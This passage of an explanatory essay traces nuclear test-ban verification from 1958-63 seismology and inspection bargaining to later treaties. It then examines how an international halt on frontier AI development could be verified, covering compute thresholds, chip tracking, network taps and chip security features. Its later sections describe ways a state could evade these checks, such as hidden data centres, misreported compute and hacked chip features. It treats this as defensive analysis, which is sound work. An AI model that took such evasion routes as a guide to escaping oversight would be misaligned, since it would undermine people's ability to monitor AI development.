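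According to Princeton University, Richards was also part of the American team that negotiated the 1996 treaty, so he was not a neutral judge of whether seismologists could verify a ban. But his figures for earthquakes and yields come from other seismologists' measurements, and they support his more modest conclusion that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had asked for in 1963, even though no Geneva system had been built.

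### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The CTBTO's network records seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive debris. According to the CTBTO, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were certified and operating in February 2026. The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. At the old Soviet test site, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2. In early 1962, Western stations could detect Soviet events only down to about magnitude 4.75, and could identify almost none of them.

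Analysts can detect much smaller events where they have records of past ones. They use the recorded waves of an earlier explosion or earthquake as a template and search new data for the same shape, which works even when the noise is larger than the signal. Kitov says this can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. When he applied the method to three days of data from the area around Lop Nur in June 2020, his program found 30 possible events, while the CTBTO's official bulletin listed one. Most happened during working hours, which suggests mining, but analysts have not yet checked them.

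At known test sites, templates may reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less, according to a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin quoted in Arms Control Today. But a template works only for events near the one it was made from, within several kilometres if the stations are fairly close and tens of kilometres if they are far away, so a country that wanted to hide a test would have good reason to choose a new site.

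Seismologists have also had to find another way to identify small events, because only fairly close stations record them. At these distances, the waves vary so much with the local rock that ordinary magnitudes are unreliable for identifying events. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* describes the usual solution, which is to compare P waves with shear waves at several frequencies. This comparison uses the same physical difference as Ms:mb.

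Very small tests can still go unnoticed, or at least unrecognised. In 1992 Richards and Frode Ringdal described a sub-kiloton nuclear explosion in Ukraine in September 1979. Nobody in the West had known about it until the Russian press mentioned it.

The dispute over China's alleged test in 2020 concerns an event of this kind. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Christopher Yeaw, the American official who published the magnitude of 2.75, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region but could not locate it precisely. The event's waves were a hundredth the size of those from a magnitude 4.75 event, the limit diplomats were discussing in 1960.

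The United States still uses chemical explosions to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. It set one off underground on 30 September 2026, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion was in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Earlier chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities produced signals five to ten times weaker than normal, according to Kitov. If a nuclear test in a large enough tunnel behaved the same way, and signals were proportional to yield, the CTBTO's detection limit would rise from 500 tons to 2.5–5 kilotons.

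## Why did better seismology not settle the dispute over on-site inspections?

Better seismology narrowed the dispute but could not settle it, because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how much risk and how much intrusion to accept. Between 1960 and the end of 1962, the United States cut the number of on-site inspections it wanted in the Soviet Union from 20 a year to between eight and ten, partly because its seismologists had found far fewer earthquakes there that could be mistaken for nuclear tests. The Soviet Union never offered more than three, and for over a year it offered none. In 1963 the two governments settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal.

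### Who would decide?

The first argument was about who could order an inspection. The experts of 1958 had left this open. The West wanted inspections to be automatic, and the Soviets wanted a veto. A veto would let a country that had tested in secret block the visit. But under an automatic rule, the number of foreign inspectors on Soviet soil would depend on how many earthquakes happened there and how well seismologists could identify them. When the American estimate of unidentified events rose at least tenfold in January 1959, so did the number of visits such a rule would require.

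In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested avoiding the problem by banning only atmospheric tests below 50 km. Khrushchev refused, arguing that all tests could be policed and that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space. The Soviets now said that governments should fix the number of inspections politically. The West still wanted technical criteria, but according to Jacobson and Stein, many of the American scientists at Technical Working Group II that winter privately came to agree with the Soviets. The earthquake counts were too uncertain for anyone to calculate a firm number of inspections.

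They also had reason to doubt that inspections would work. The Livermore laboratory had commissioned the Stanford Research Institute to study the problem during the Hardtack II tests, and the institute found that inspectors would have a fairly small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a hidden explosion. Although the American delegation was free to keep this quiet, it mentioned the problem in a plenary session, attached the study to the record and let the project's director brief Yevgeny Fedorov in private. It did not press the point, and the Soviets replied with a short denial.

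### Twenty inspections and a threshold

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought meant about 20 kt. It gave up automatic inspections and accepted an annual quota, probably 30% of unidentified events, which its officials thought would deter cheating. They expected about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and the same number in the United States and Britain together.

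The threshold made verification easier by permitting small tests. Most of the earthquakes that analysts could not identify were small, so they no longer needed to identify them. The threshold would then fall as joint research helped seismologists identify weaker events.

The chief Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, at first rejected the threshold and offered temporary rules for inspection instead. The rules set limits on depth and search area that Gnome would later have defeated. They also excluded events under the ocean that produced no underwater sound, and any event that experts identified within 48 hours as the foreshock or aftershock of an earthquake. On 19 March he accepted the threshold and the research, but not the quota. He also wanted a moratorium on tests below the threshold, although nobody would be able to verify compliance.

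The two sides then disagreed about the control posts. In May the Americans proposed 47 posts in the first phase, 21 of them in the Soviet Union. The Soviets proposed 68, with only 15 on their own territory and more in the southern hemisphere, where the Western powers often tested. The Soviets would allow no inspections during this phase, which would last about four years, while the West wanted inspections to begin after two years. A study sponsored by the Defense Department estimated that the 21 Soviet posts would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate included large airfields and hired icebreakers, and officials discarded it a few weeks later, as Richards and Zavales recount.

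By March 1961 the Soviets were offering three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators still asked for 20, but now offered to accept 20 each in the United States and Britain. They later lowered the request to between 12 and 20.

The Soviets withdrew even their offer of three on-site inspections a year on 28 November 1961, after they had resumed testing. They proposed an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and another moratorium on underground tests until the powers agreed on controls. The West refused, and the Geneva conference ended in January 1962. In March the talks moved to a new committee of 18 countries, eight of them non-aligned. The Soviets argued there that national technical means were enough to monitor a complete ban.

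### Better detection, more suspects

That same month, American and British experts compared what different systems could detect. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) contains their estimates.

| System | Smallest Soviet event detected | Shallow Soviet events detected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Western stations outside the Soviet Union, 1962 | magnitude 4.75 | about 125 |
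| The same, with improvements expected by 1965 | magnitude 4.2 | about 300 |
| Geneva system, not available much before 1965 | magnitude 3.75 | about 1,000 |

A network that detects smaller events also records many more earthquakes, which have to be distinguished from explosions. Better detection therefore creates more candidates for inspection unless identification also improves. In March 1962, experts could identify shallow Soviet earthquakes only if they were large. Seismologists found that summer that they had been counting too many earthquakes, but the lower count did not remove this problem.

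US officials expected the British to use the joint findings to argue for monitoring from outside the testing country. The State Department told its negotiators that the findings gave no reason to change the view that monitoring underground tests required an international system.

In March the United States also dropped the magnitude 4.75 threshold from its proposal, partly because magnitudes were hard to determine. The proposal now covered all underground tests. The United States offered to hold most inspections in Siberia and only a few in the heart of the Soviet Union. It wanted heads of government to declare periodically that they were not preparing to test, and it wanted each side to have the right to visit the other's declared test sites.

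### The two drafts of August 1962

The Vela results released in July 1962 allowed the Americans to reduce their demands. On 27 August, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties and said they would accept either.

The first draft treaty would ban all tests. Countries would own and staff most of the monitoring stations, and a scientific commission with four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members would set standards and run a few stations. Inspectors could visit the site of any event that had not been identified as an earthquake by its first motion or depth, up to an annual quota. The draft left the quota blank, but Western delegates said it would be lower than the previous 12 to 20. According to Richards and Zavales, Vela data now suggested that the Soviet Union would have only about 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more a year.

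The second draft covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and contained no inspections or control organisation at all.

The Soviet Union rejected the proposed inspections, saying the West wanted them in order to collect military intelligence, especially on targets. It also rejected the partial ban, which it said would "legalize" underground tests. The Western delegates replied that the inspectors could all come from non-aligned countries. James Barrington, the Burmese delegate, asked whether the commission could also choose which events to inspect. The West refused because it wanted the opposing nuclear side to choose. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Americans were counting on their own intelligence to pick the sites. This would have made a small quota of inspections much more effective, but it also gave the Soviets some reason to associate inspections with spying.

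Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, told a Senate subcommittee that the new system would detect explosions down to about 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in loose alluvium. The system the West had proposed in 1961 would have detected explosions down to 1 kt in tuff. The Americans had used what they learned from Vela to propose a less intrusive system rather than to lower the risk. Jacobson and Stein calculate that the new draft left the West with about the same risk it had thought it was accepting in March, before the Vela results.

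### Sealed stations

In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists tried to break the deadlock by proposing sealed seismographs that would record automatically inside the countries being monitored. They made the proposal in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on science and world affairs. One of the Soviets was Yuri Riznichenko, who had led the attack on the Hardtack II magnitudes in 1959. Reporters and diplomats soon called the instruments "black boxes". The six scientists wrote that an international commission with such records would "need to request very few on-site inspections".

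The Cuban missile crisis in October made both governments more eager to agree. On 3 December the Soviet Union proposed replacing both foreign-supervised posts and inspections with sealed stations. A week later it named three sites, near Yakutsk, Kokchetav and Bodaibo, and said foreigners could help deliver and replace the equipment. This was its first offer in over a year to let foreigners into the country to monitor a test ban.

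The Americans welcomed the idea but thought that only one of the three sites was suitable and that they would need more stations. They also thought the boxes would reduce the need for inspections, not remove it. Britain suggested that experts meet to examine the details. The Soviets wanted the West to accept the principle first.

Non-aligned delegates were meanwhile looking for a compromise between compulsory inspection and inspection only with the host country's consent. Arthur Lall of India suggested an annual quota of invitations to inspect, though he later admitted that his proposal did not oblige any country to issue one. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico argued that if a country refused to invite inspectors, the others should be as free to leave the treaty as if it had broken a rule on compulsory inspection. The Soviet Union would have kept its veto under this plan, but using it could have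 led others to withdraw.

### "Two to three"

On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two to three inspections a year in earthquake areas. Inspectors would fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows, and would carry no cameras. He still thought inspections unnecessary, but said he understood that the US Senate would not approve a treaty without them. Jacobson and Stein quote Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who said Kennedy was "exhilarated".

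Khrushchev also puzzled the Americans by writing in the letter that Arthur Dean, their negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October that two to four inspections would be enough. The two men had spoken in English, and Dean said he had told Kuznetsov that two or three would not be enough and had mentioned only eight to ten.

A second conversation may have added to the confusion. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met Fedorov privately in Washington. Wiesner said that if the Soviets again accepted a small number of inspections, he was confident the United States could lower its figure, which until then had been at least 12. He did not mention a number as low as three or four. But Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three again because he believed the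 Americans would accept it. When they did not, he felt betrayed and said he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

The misunderstanding probably explains the timing of the Soviet offer and why Khrushchev was so bitter afterwards. It does not explain the number of inspections, because the Soviets had already offered three by March 1961, long before Dean or Wiesner spoke to anyone.

Kennedy replied on 28 December that he wanted eight to ten inspections, including some outside earthquake areas, and personally promised that the United States would not use them to spy. Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963 to inspections outside earthquake areas. A week later, William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, began talks with Soviet representatives, and Kennedy postponed the underground tests due in Nevada.

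The negotiators agreed that each country would run its own stations and send the records to an international centre. They exchanged lists of their existing stations, 76 American and 73 Soviet. They also agreed on three sites for sealed stations in each country, but the Americans wanted at least seven in the Soviet Union and the Soviets would not accept more than three.

The negotiators made less progress on inspections. The Americans asked for eight to ten, and hinted that they might accept slightly fewer if the arrangements were good enough. They proposed rules for choosing events, the size and shape of the search area, the inspectors' methods and equipment, and ways to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites. The Soviets refused to discuss any of this until the West accepted two to three inspections. On 31 January the Soviets ended the talks, and the United States resumed underground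 testing on 8 February.

Jacobson and Stein suspect that the gap between the two sides was wider than the five or six inspections a year that newspapers saw, because the Soviets would not say what an inspection would consist of. The Americans had a point, since ten visits confined to the wrong valley would be less useful than three with freedom to search and drill. But the Soviets could reasonably suspect that technical talks would go on indefinitely, as they had since 1958.

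### What would 30% have meant in 1962?

In February 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect 30% of unidentified events and expected this to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, so they must have expected about 67 unidentified events a year there (20 ÷ 0.3). By August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 a year above the same magnitude. Neither government proposed applying the 1960 rule to the 1962 data, but doing so would have given 3 to 5 inspections a year, which is about what the Soviet Union offered.

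One reply is that the Americans had dropped the threshold, so smaller events counted too, which makes a large difference to the number of inspections. Congress heard in March 1963 that the Soviet Union had 75 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 that showed no sign of being natural, and another 75 that were doubtful. The 30% rule would give about 22 inspections for the first group and 45 for both groups together.

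The table shows how likely inspectors would be to visit the site of a single hidden test if they chose events at random. Nine inspections is the middle of the American range.

| Unidentified Soviet events per year | 30% quota | Chance with 3 inspections | Chance with 9 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (above magnitude 4.75, implied in 1960) | 20 | 4% | 13% |
| 12 (above magnitude 4.75, 1962) | about 4 | 25% | 75% |
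| 75 (above magnitude 4.0, no indication, 1963) | about 22 | 4% | 12% |
| 150 (above magnitude 4.0, no proof, 1963) | 45 | 2% | 6% |

For explosions above magnitude 4.75, nine inspections would have given much better coverage than the 30% the Americans had thought sufficient in 1960, but for smaller explosions the coverage would have been much worse. The American request for nine does not follow from the 30% rule in either case. The Soviet figure doesn't follow from it either, since it stayed at three while the number of events fell by four-fifths, so both numbers look like bargaining figures.

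Another reply is that inspectors could visit the right place and find nothing. With location errors of 10 to 20 km, they would have had roughly 300 to 1,250 square kilometres to search. If they found proof at only half of the test sites they visited, every chance in the table would halve, and they would need six inspections instead of three. But this was already true in 1960, when the Americans knew about the Stanford study and still thought 30% was enough. The difficulty of finding proof therefore supports more inspections in general, but gives little reason to raise the share after the number of events had fallen.

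### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and settle for a partial one.

The talks opened on 15 July. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet his Soviet colleagues, but the Soviets said they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the Americans gave up on banning underground tests and turned to the previous August's draft of a partial ban. The delegates initialled a treaty on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

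The treaty provided for no inspections, control posts or international organisation. Each country was to monitor the others with its own instruments, as the Soviets had wanted since 1962, but the treaty banned only the kinds of test that the West thought it could monitor this way. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them.

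The United States could not fully verify even the partial ban. In 1962 Nitze admitted that the country could not tell whether the Soviets were testing in deep space, and the first satellites designed to watch for such tests were not launched until autumn 1963. American officials also thought they would miss atmospheric tests below 1 kt without stations in the Soviet Union, and they had no way to prove a test in a Soviet lake. They included lakes in the ban anyway, reasoning that the United States would never want to test in Lake Michigan and that the Soviets might feel bound by the rule.

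### How much risk was too much?

The treatment of lakes suggests that American officials applied different standards of proof to different kinds of test. They accepted weak verification where cheating seemed unlikely or of little benefit, and demanded stronger verification for underground tests, which both sides wanted for weapons development. This is a sensible way to judge risk, but it depends on estimates of what a cheater would gain, about which seismologists had no special knowledge.

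The American position on small explosions also changed. In 1960 the United States offered to let both sides test underground up to what it believed was about 20 kt. Two years later Nitze told senators that under a complete ban the Soviets could hide tests of 2 or 3 kt in alluvium with some confidence, and could study most of the important principles of weapon design below 3 kt. Opponents took this as an argument against the treaty, although the United States had been willing to permit much larger tests in 1960. They could reasonably answer that a threshold would have allowed small tests by both sides, whereas under a complete ban only a cheater would carry them out.

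Better seismology could lower the size of the largest test that might escape detection, but it could not determine whether a hidden 3 kt test would matter. Barth found that American scientists in 1959 held quite different views of what made a control system adequate, even though they agreed about the data. Richards and Zavales see the same problem in the 1958 Bethe panel, whose scientists had to judge which capabilities were acceptable as well as which were possible.

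### Spies

The Soviet fear of espionage was genuine enough, since the United States had flown U-2 spy planes over the country until May 1960. But inspections would have been a much slower way to spy than U-2 flights. Ten inspections a year, at 1,250 square kilometres each, would have covered less than 0.1% of Soviet territory. The inspectors would have travelled in Soviet aircraft, and the Soviets could have kept them out of sensitive bases.

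The Soviets refused to discuss these precautions in January 1963, which suggests that espionage was not the only obstacle. Fear of espionage could explain why they preferred no inspections, but it explains less clearly why they would accept three and not eight.

Khrushchev gave a political explanation, telling Cousins that his opponents at home and in China would say every concession led the West to ask for another. He had a stake in the dispute and was speaking after the talks had failed, but his account fits the sequence of events. He had made a concession in December, and the Americans had responded by asking for three times as many inspections and a long list of technical rules.

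### The Senate and the laboratories

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty and wanted a larger majority. Some members of Congress had paid little attention to the drafts of August 1962 because they were sure the Soviets would reject them. When Khrushchev's letter made a treaty look possible, they began to object.

On 24 January 1963 Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman from California, urged Kennedy to return to the American terms of 1958 and refuse to negotiate on them. He seems to have meant 20 inspections and 19 internationally staffed posts in the Soviet Union. He did not want to reduce the number of inspections to reflect the lower earthquake counts, although earthquake counts had been the main technical argument for a high number. A week later, on the day the talks ended, Edward Teller told influential Republicans that accepting the Soviet terms would amount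 to an unpoliced moratorium.

Richards and Zavales think that a complete ban would not have passed the Senate even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections. The debate on the partial treaty supports their view. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, approved that treaty on four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, also made his support depend on vigorous underground testing. John Foster, his counterpart at Livermore, opposed the treaty anyway. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, in return for a promise to continue the underground tests that a complete ban would have stopped.

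A smaller American demand for inspections would not have won over people who wanted to keep testing. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the Senate was not the only reason for his position, and nothing suggests he was insincere. But he could not have accepted three inspections without giving his opponents an easy argument.

### Bad news first

The order of the discoveries also helped opponents of a ban. The weaker Hardtack II signals and the theory of decoupling came in 1959, when the negotiators were still working out their positions. The lower earthquake counts came in July 1962, after the moratorium had collapsed and the Soviets had withdrawn their offer of inspections. The best identification method came a month before Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. If the Americans had known in 1960 that only 10 to 15 events a year would be unidentified, their own formula would have led them to ask for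 three to five inspections, and the Soviets were then prepared to negotiate about a threshold.

Each side could use better seismology to support the position it already held. The Americans responded to the good Vela results by asking for fewer inspections and a lighter control system in new drafts, which they presented seven weeks after publishing the results. But the same results encouraged the Soviets to say that no inspections were necessary.

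Padilla Nervo, who had listened to both sides for months, told the committee in September 1962 that inspection was only the apparent cause of the deadlock. He blamed domestic politics, prestige, suspicion and the "tempting dream" of gaining a military lead from a few more tests.

### When the Soviets said yes

The Soviet position on monitoring later changed, so we can see how much the American position had depended on it. The main account is *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Van der Vink and Paine both had a stake in the subject. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that put seismographs in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink worked for IRIS, the university consortium that later helped build a larger network there.

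In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kt. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, and President Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the figure to 150 kt because the secretary of defence insisted. Van der Vink and Paine say that stations outside the Soviet Union could easily have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with the American weapons programme than with verification.

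During talks on a complete test ban in 1979, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, without waiting for agreement on a full network. The Soviets accepted a few months later. By then they had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports. The United States decided that it could not supply the equipment.

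In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev's government stopped testing for 19 months and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. President Reagan declined. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the NRDC to install three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan, far more than Khrushchev had ever offered near a Soviet weapons test site. Members of Congress proposed in 1987 that the US Geological Survey install 12 more. The White House rejected the plan, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union.

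American standards had also changed. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered it adequate to estimate the yield of a Soviet test to within a factor of two. The Reagan administration did not, and accused the Soviets of "likely" violations of the 150 kt limit. The accusation rested partly on a cautious choice by the Air Force's scientific advisers. They knew that explosions in Kazakhstan gave stronger signals than explosions of the same yield in Nevada, but corrected for only about half the difference the data suggested, so Soviet tests looked too large.

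Reagan wanted a new method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The Soviets agreed to this as well. At a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX reportedly gave the yield of an American test as 155 to 163 kt, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, put it at 140 kt, which they said was the planned yield.

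CORRTEX needs a hole drilled next to an announced explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a complete ban, wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues in government saw this as an advantage, because CORRTEX took up time that could otherwise have gone toward a ban. His account is stronger evidence than a similar charge from the NRDC would be, because he shared his colleagues' aim. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle in the 1980s was American unwillingness to stop testing rather than the difficulty of verification.

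This argument is convincing for the 1980s but applies only partly to 1963. Seismologists knew much less in Kennedy's time, and he wanted a complete ban, which Reagan did not. Gorbachev was also a very different leader from Khrushchev. The Obninsk case is the most useful comparison because the Soviet government accepted the station about five years before Gorbachev came to power. It was evidently willing to compromise on secrecy when relations were good enough. But a fixed seismograph is less intrusive than a team of foreign inspectors, so the case does not show that Khrushchev would have accepted eight inspections.

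On-site inspection eventually became an accepted part of a complete test ban. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, after negotiators in Geneva had failed to reach unanimity. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised inspections in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China still refuse to ratify the treaty, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

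## What would an AI halt have to verify, and what can be checked today?

An AI halt would be an agreed, temporary stop to developing AI systems more capable than those that exist. Governments that agreed to one would have to show each other that they had stopped, much as under a test ban. At the end of 2026, inspectors could count the chips in any data centre they could enter, and satellites could probably find most large data centres that nobody had tried to hide. But nobody had a proven way to tell from instruments what a rival's chips were computing, and some AI research needs so few chips that no known method would reliably find them.

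### What would stop, and what would continue?

Developers build an AI model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of writing, usually on thousands of specialised chips running for months. In post-training, developers improve the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

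A halt could let companies keep running their existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would allow this. Permitted and forbidden work would then use the same chips in the same buildings, which would make verification much harder than if every chip were switched off.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single additions or multiplications) and further training of existing models above 10^23. It would monitor training starting at 10^22. Other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four cap training, at limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

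A large training run leaves the most traces. Somebody has to buy, house, power and cool thousands of chips, the chips exchange data constantly while they work, and many employees know about the run.

A developer can train an existing model further in a data centre that also serves customers, so the building and its electricity bill may look normal. Evidence of the training is in the traffic between chips, the code the chips run and any unexplained improvement in the model.

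Research can leave little for inspectors to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, could be developed with the computing power of fewer than eight high-end chips. He considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. They also need rare skills, and Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier research.

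### How many chips make 10^26 operations?

Much of the debate about regulation concerns training runs of 10^26 operations. A processor in Nvidia's GB200 systems, in use in 2026, can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed:

- Each chip does 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^15 useful operations a second.
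- The run therefore needs 10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 1.16 million chip-days.
- With 10,000 chips it takes 116 days, and with 100,000 it takes less than 12.

Researchers usually measure data centres in "H100-equivalents", after an older Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 operations a second. The table uses that unit and assumes the same 40% utilisation. The power figures follow Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s.

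| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, mainly because of their unusual cooling equipment. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. An owner who actively hides a site might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although that would be difficult.

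Satellite monitoring therefore suits a ceiling of 10^26 fairly well, because a single site small enough to go unnoticed would need years to reach it. It does not suit a ceiling of 10^24, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Splitting the work among several small sites would make either ceiling harder to monitor.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. Very few companies can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors.

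Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has traced only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Probably no single owner has most of them, but a million H100s working together could do 10^26 operations in three days.

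### Six layers

The most detailed plan for checking compliance comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide verification into four jobs:

1. Confirm that the owner of a data centre has described its work truthfully.
2. Confirm that this work obeys the rules.
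3. Confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

A cheat would exploit whichever of the four jobs the inspectors did worst, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle do all four. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

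The table combines their assessments with those of Scher and Thiergart, and adds physical inspection.

| Check | What it would show | State of development | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran, and roughly where it is | Early versions on sale, probably hackable by a state | Years, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps and secure add-on processors | Whether a cluster did only its declared work | Designs, largely untested | Under two years for one add-on version |
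| Power and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems | Years |
| Physical inspection | How many chips are on site, and whether any leave | Usable now | None |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, chip purchases, recruitment | In use for other purposes | None |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, effectiveness uncertain | Little |

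The estimate of under two years dates from November 2024 and covers only design and testing. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, so the technologies that could be used for the hardest checks are also the least ready.

#### Chips that report on themselves

Secure boot, a chip feature, allows only approved system software to run, and that software could record everything the chip does. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a secret model without seeing the model, and prevents the owner from seeing or altering the test. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenMined, a privacy group. Anthropic was cooperating, but a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat would be much harder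 to guard against, and Baker and colleagues expect that it could hack the current versions.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of the server. This works only while the chip's digital key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

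#### Watching the traffic

In a large training run, chips constantly send each other huge numerical updates, whereas a chip answering a user's question needs to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but not training updates. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

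This would stop thousands of chips from training a model together, but each group of chips could still train one on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10^23 operations in 23 days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months. The method therefore suits a high limit on training compute better than the draft treaty's low limits.

A network tap would instead record the traffic so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world, which is simpler than attaching one to every chip. The design is still schematic. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a loose precedent. It let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh and scan departing vehicles, but not enter the factories.

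Recorded traffic is useful only if inspectors can check what it means. One way is to repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. The inspectors would need a computer cluster that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

#### Accounting for every chip-hour

Another approach is to add up all the declared work and check that too little computing time remains for a forbidden run. Power meters and other sensors would help estimate the total, but a violation smaller than their margin of error could go undetected.

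Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies start doing something like this themselves. Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They say the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

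A 6% error might be tolerable for a slowdown, but it is large for a halt. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 48 days.

Anthropic has begun publishing how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This is a useful trial of the method, but Anthropic volunteered for it.

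#### Going to look

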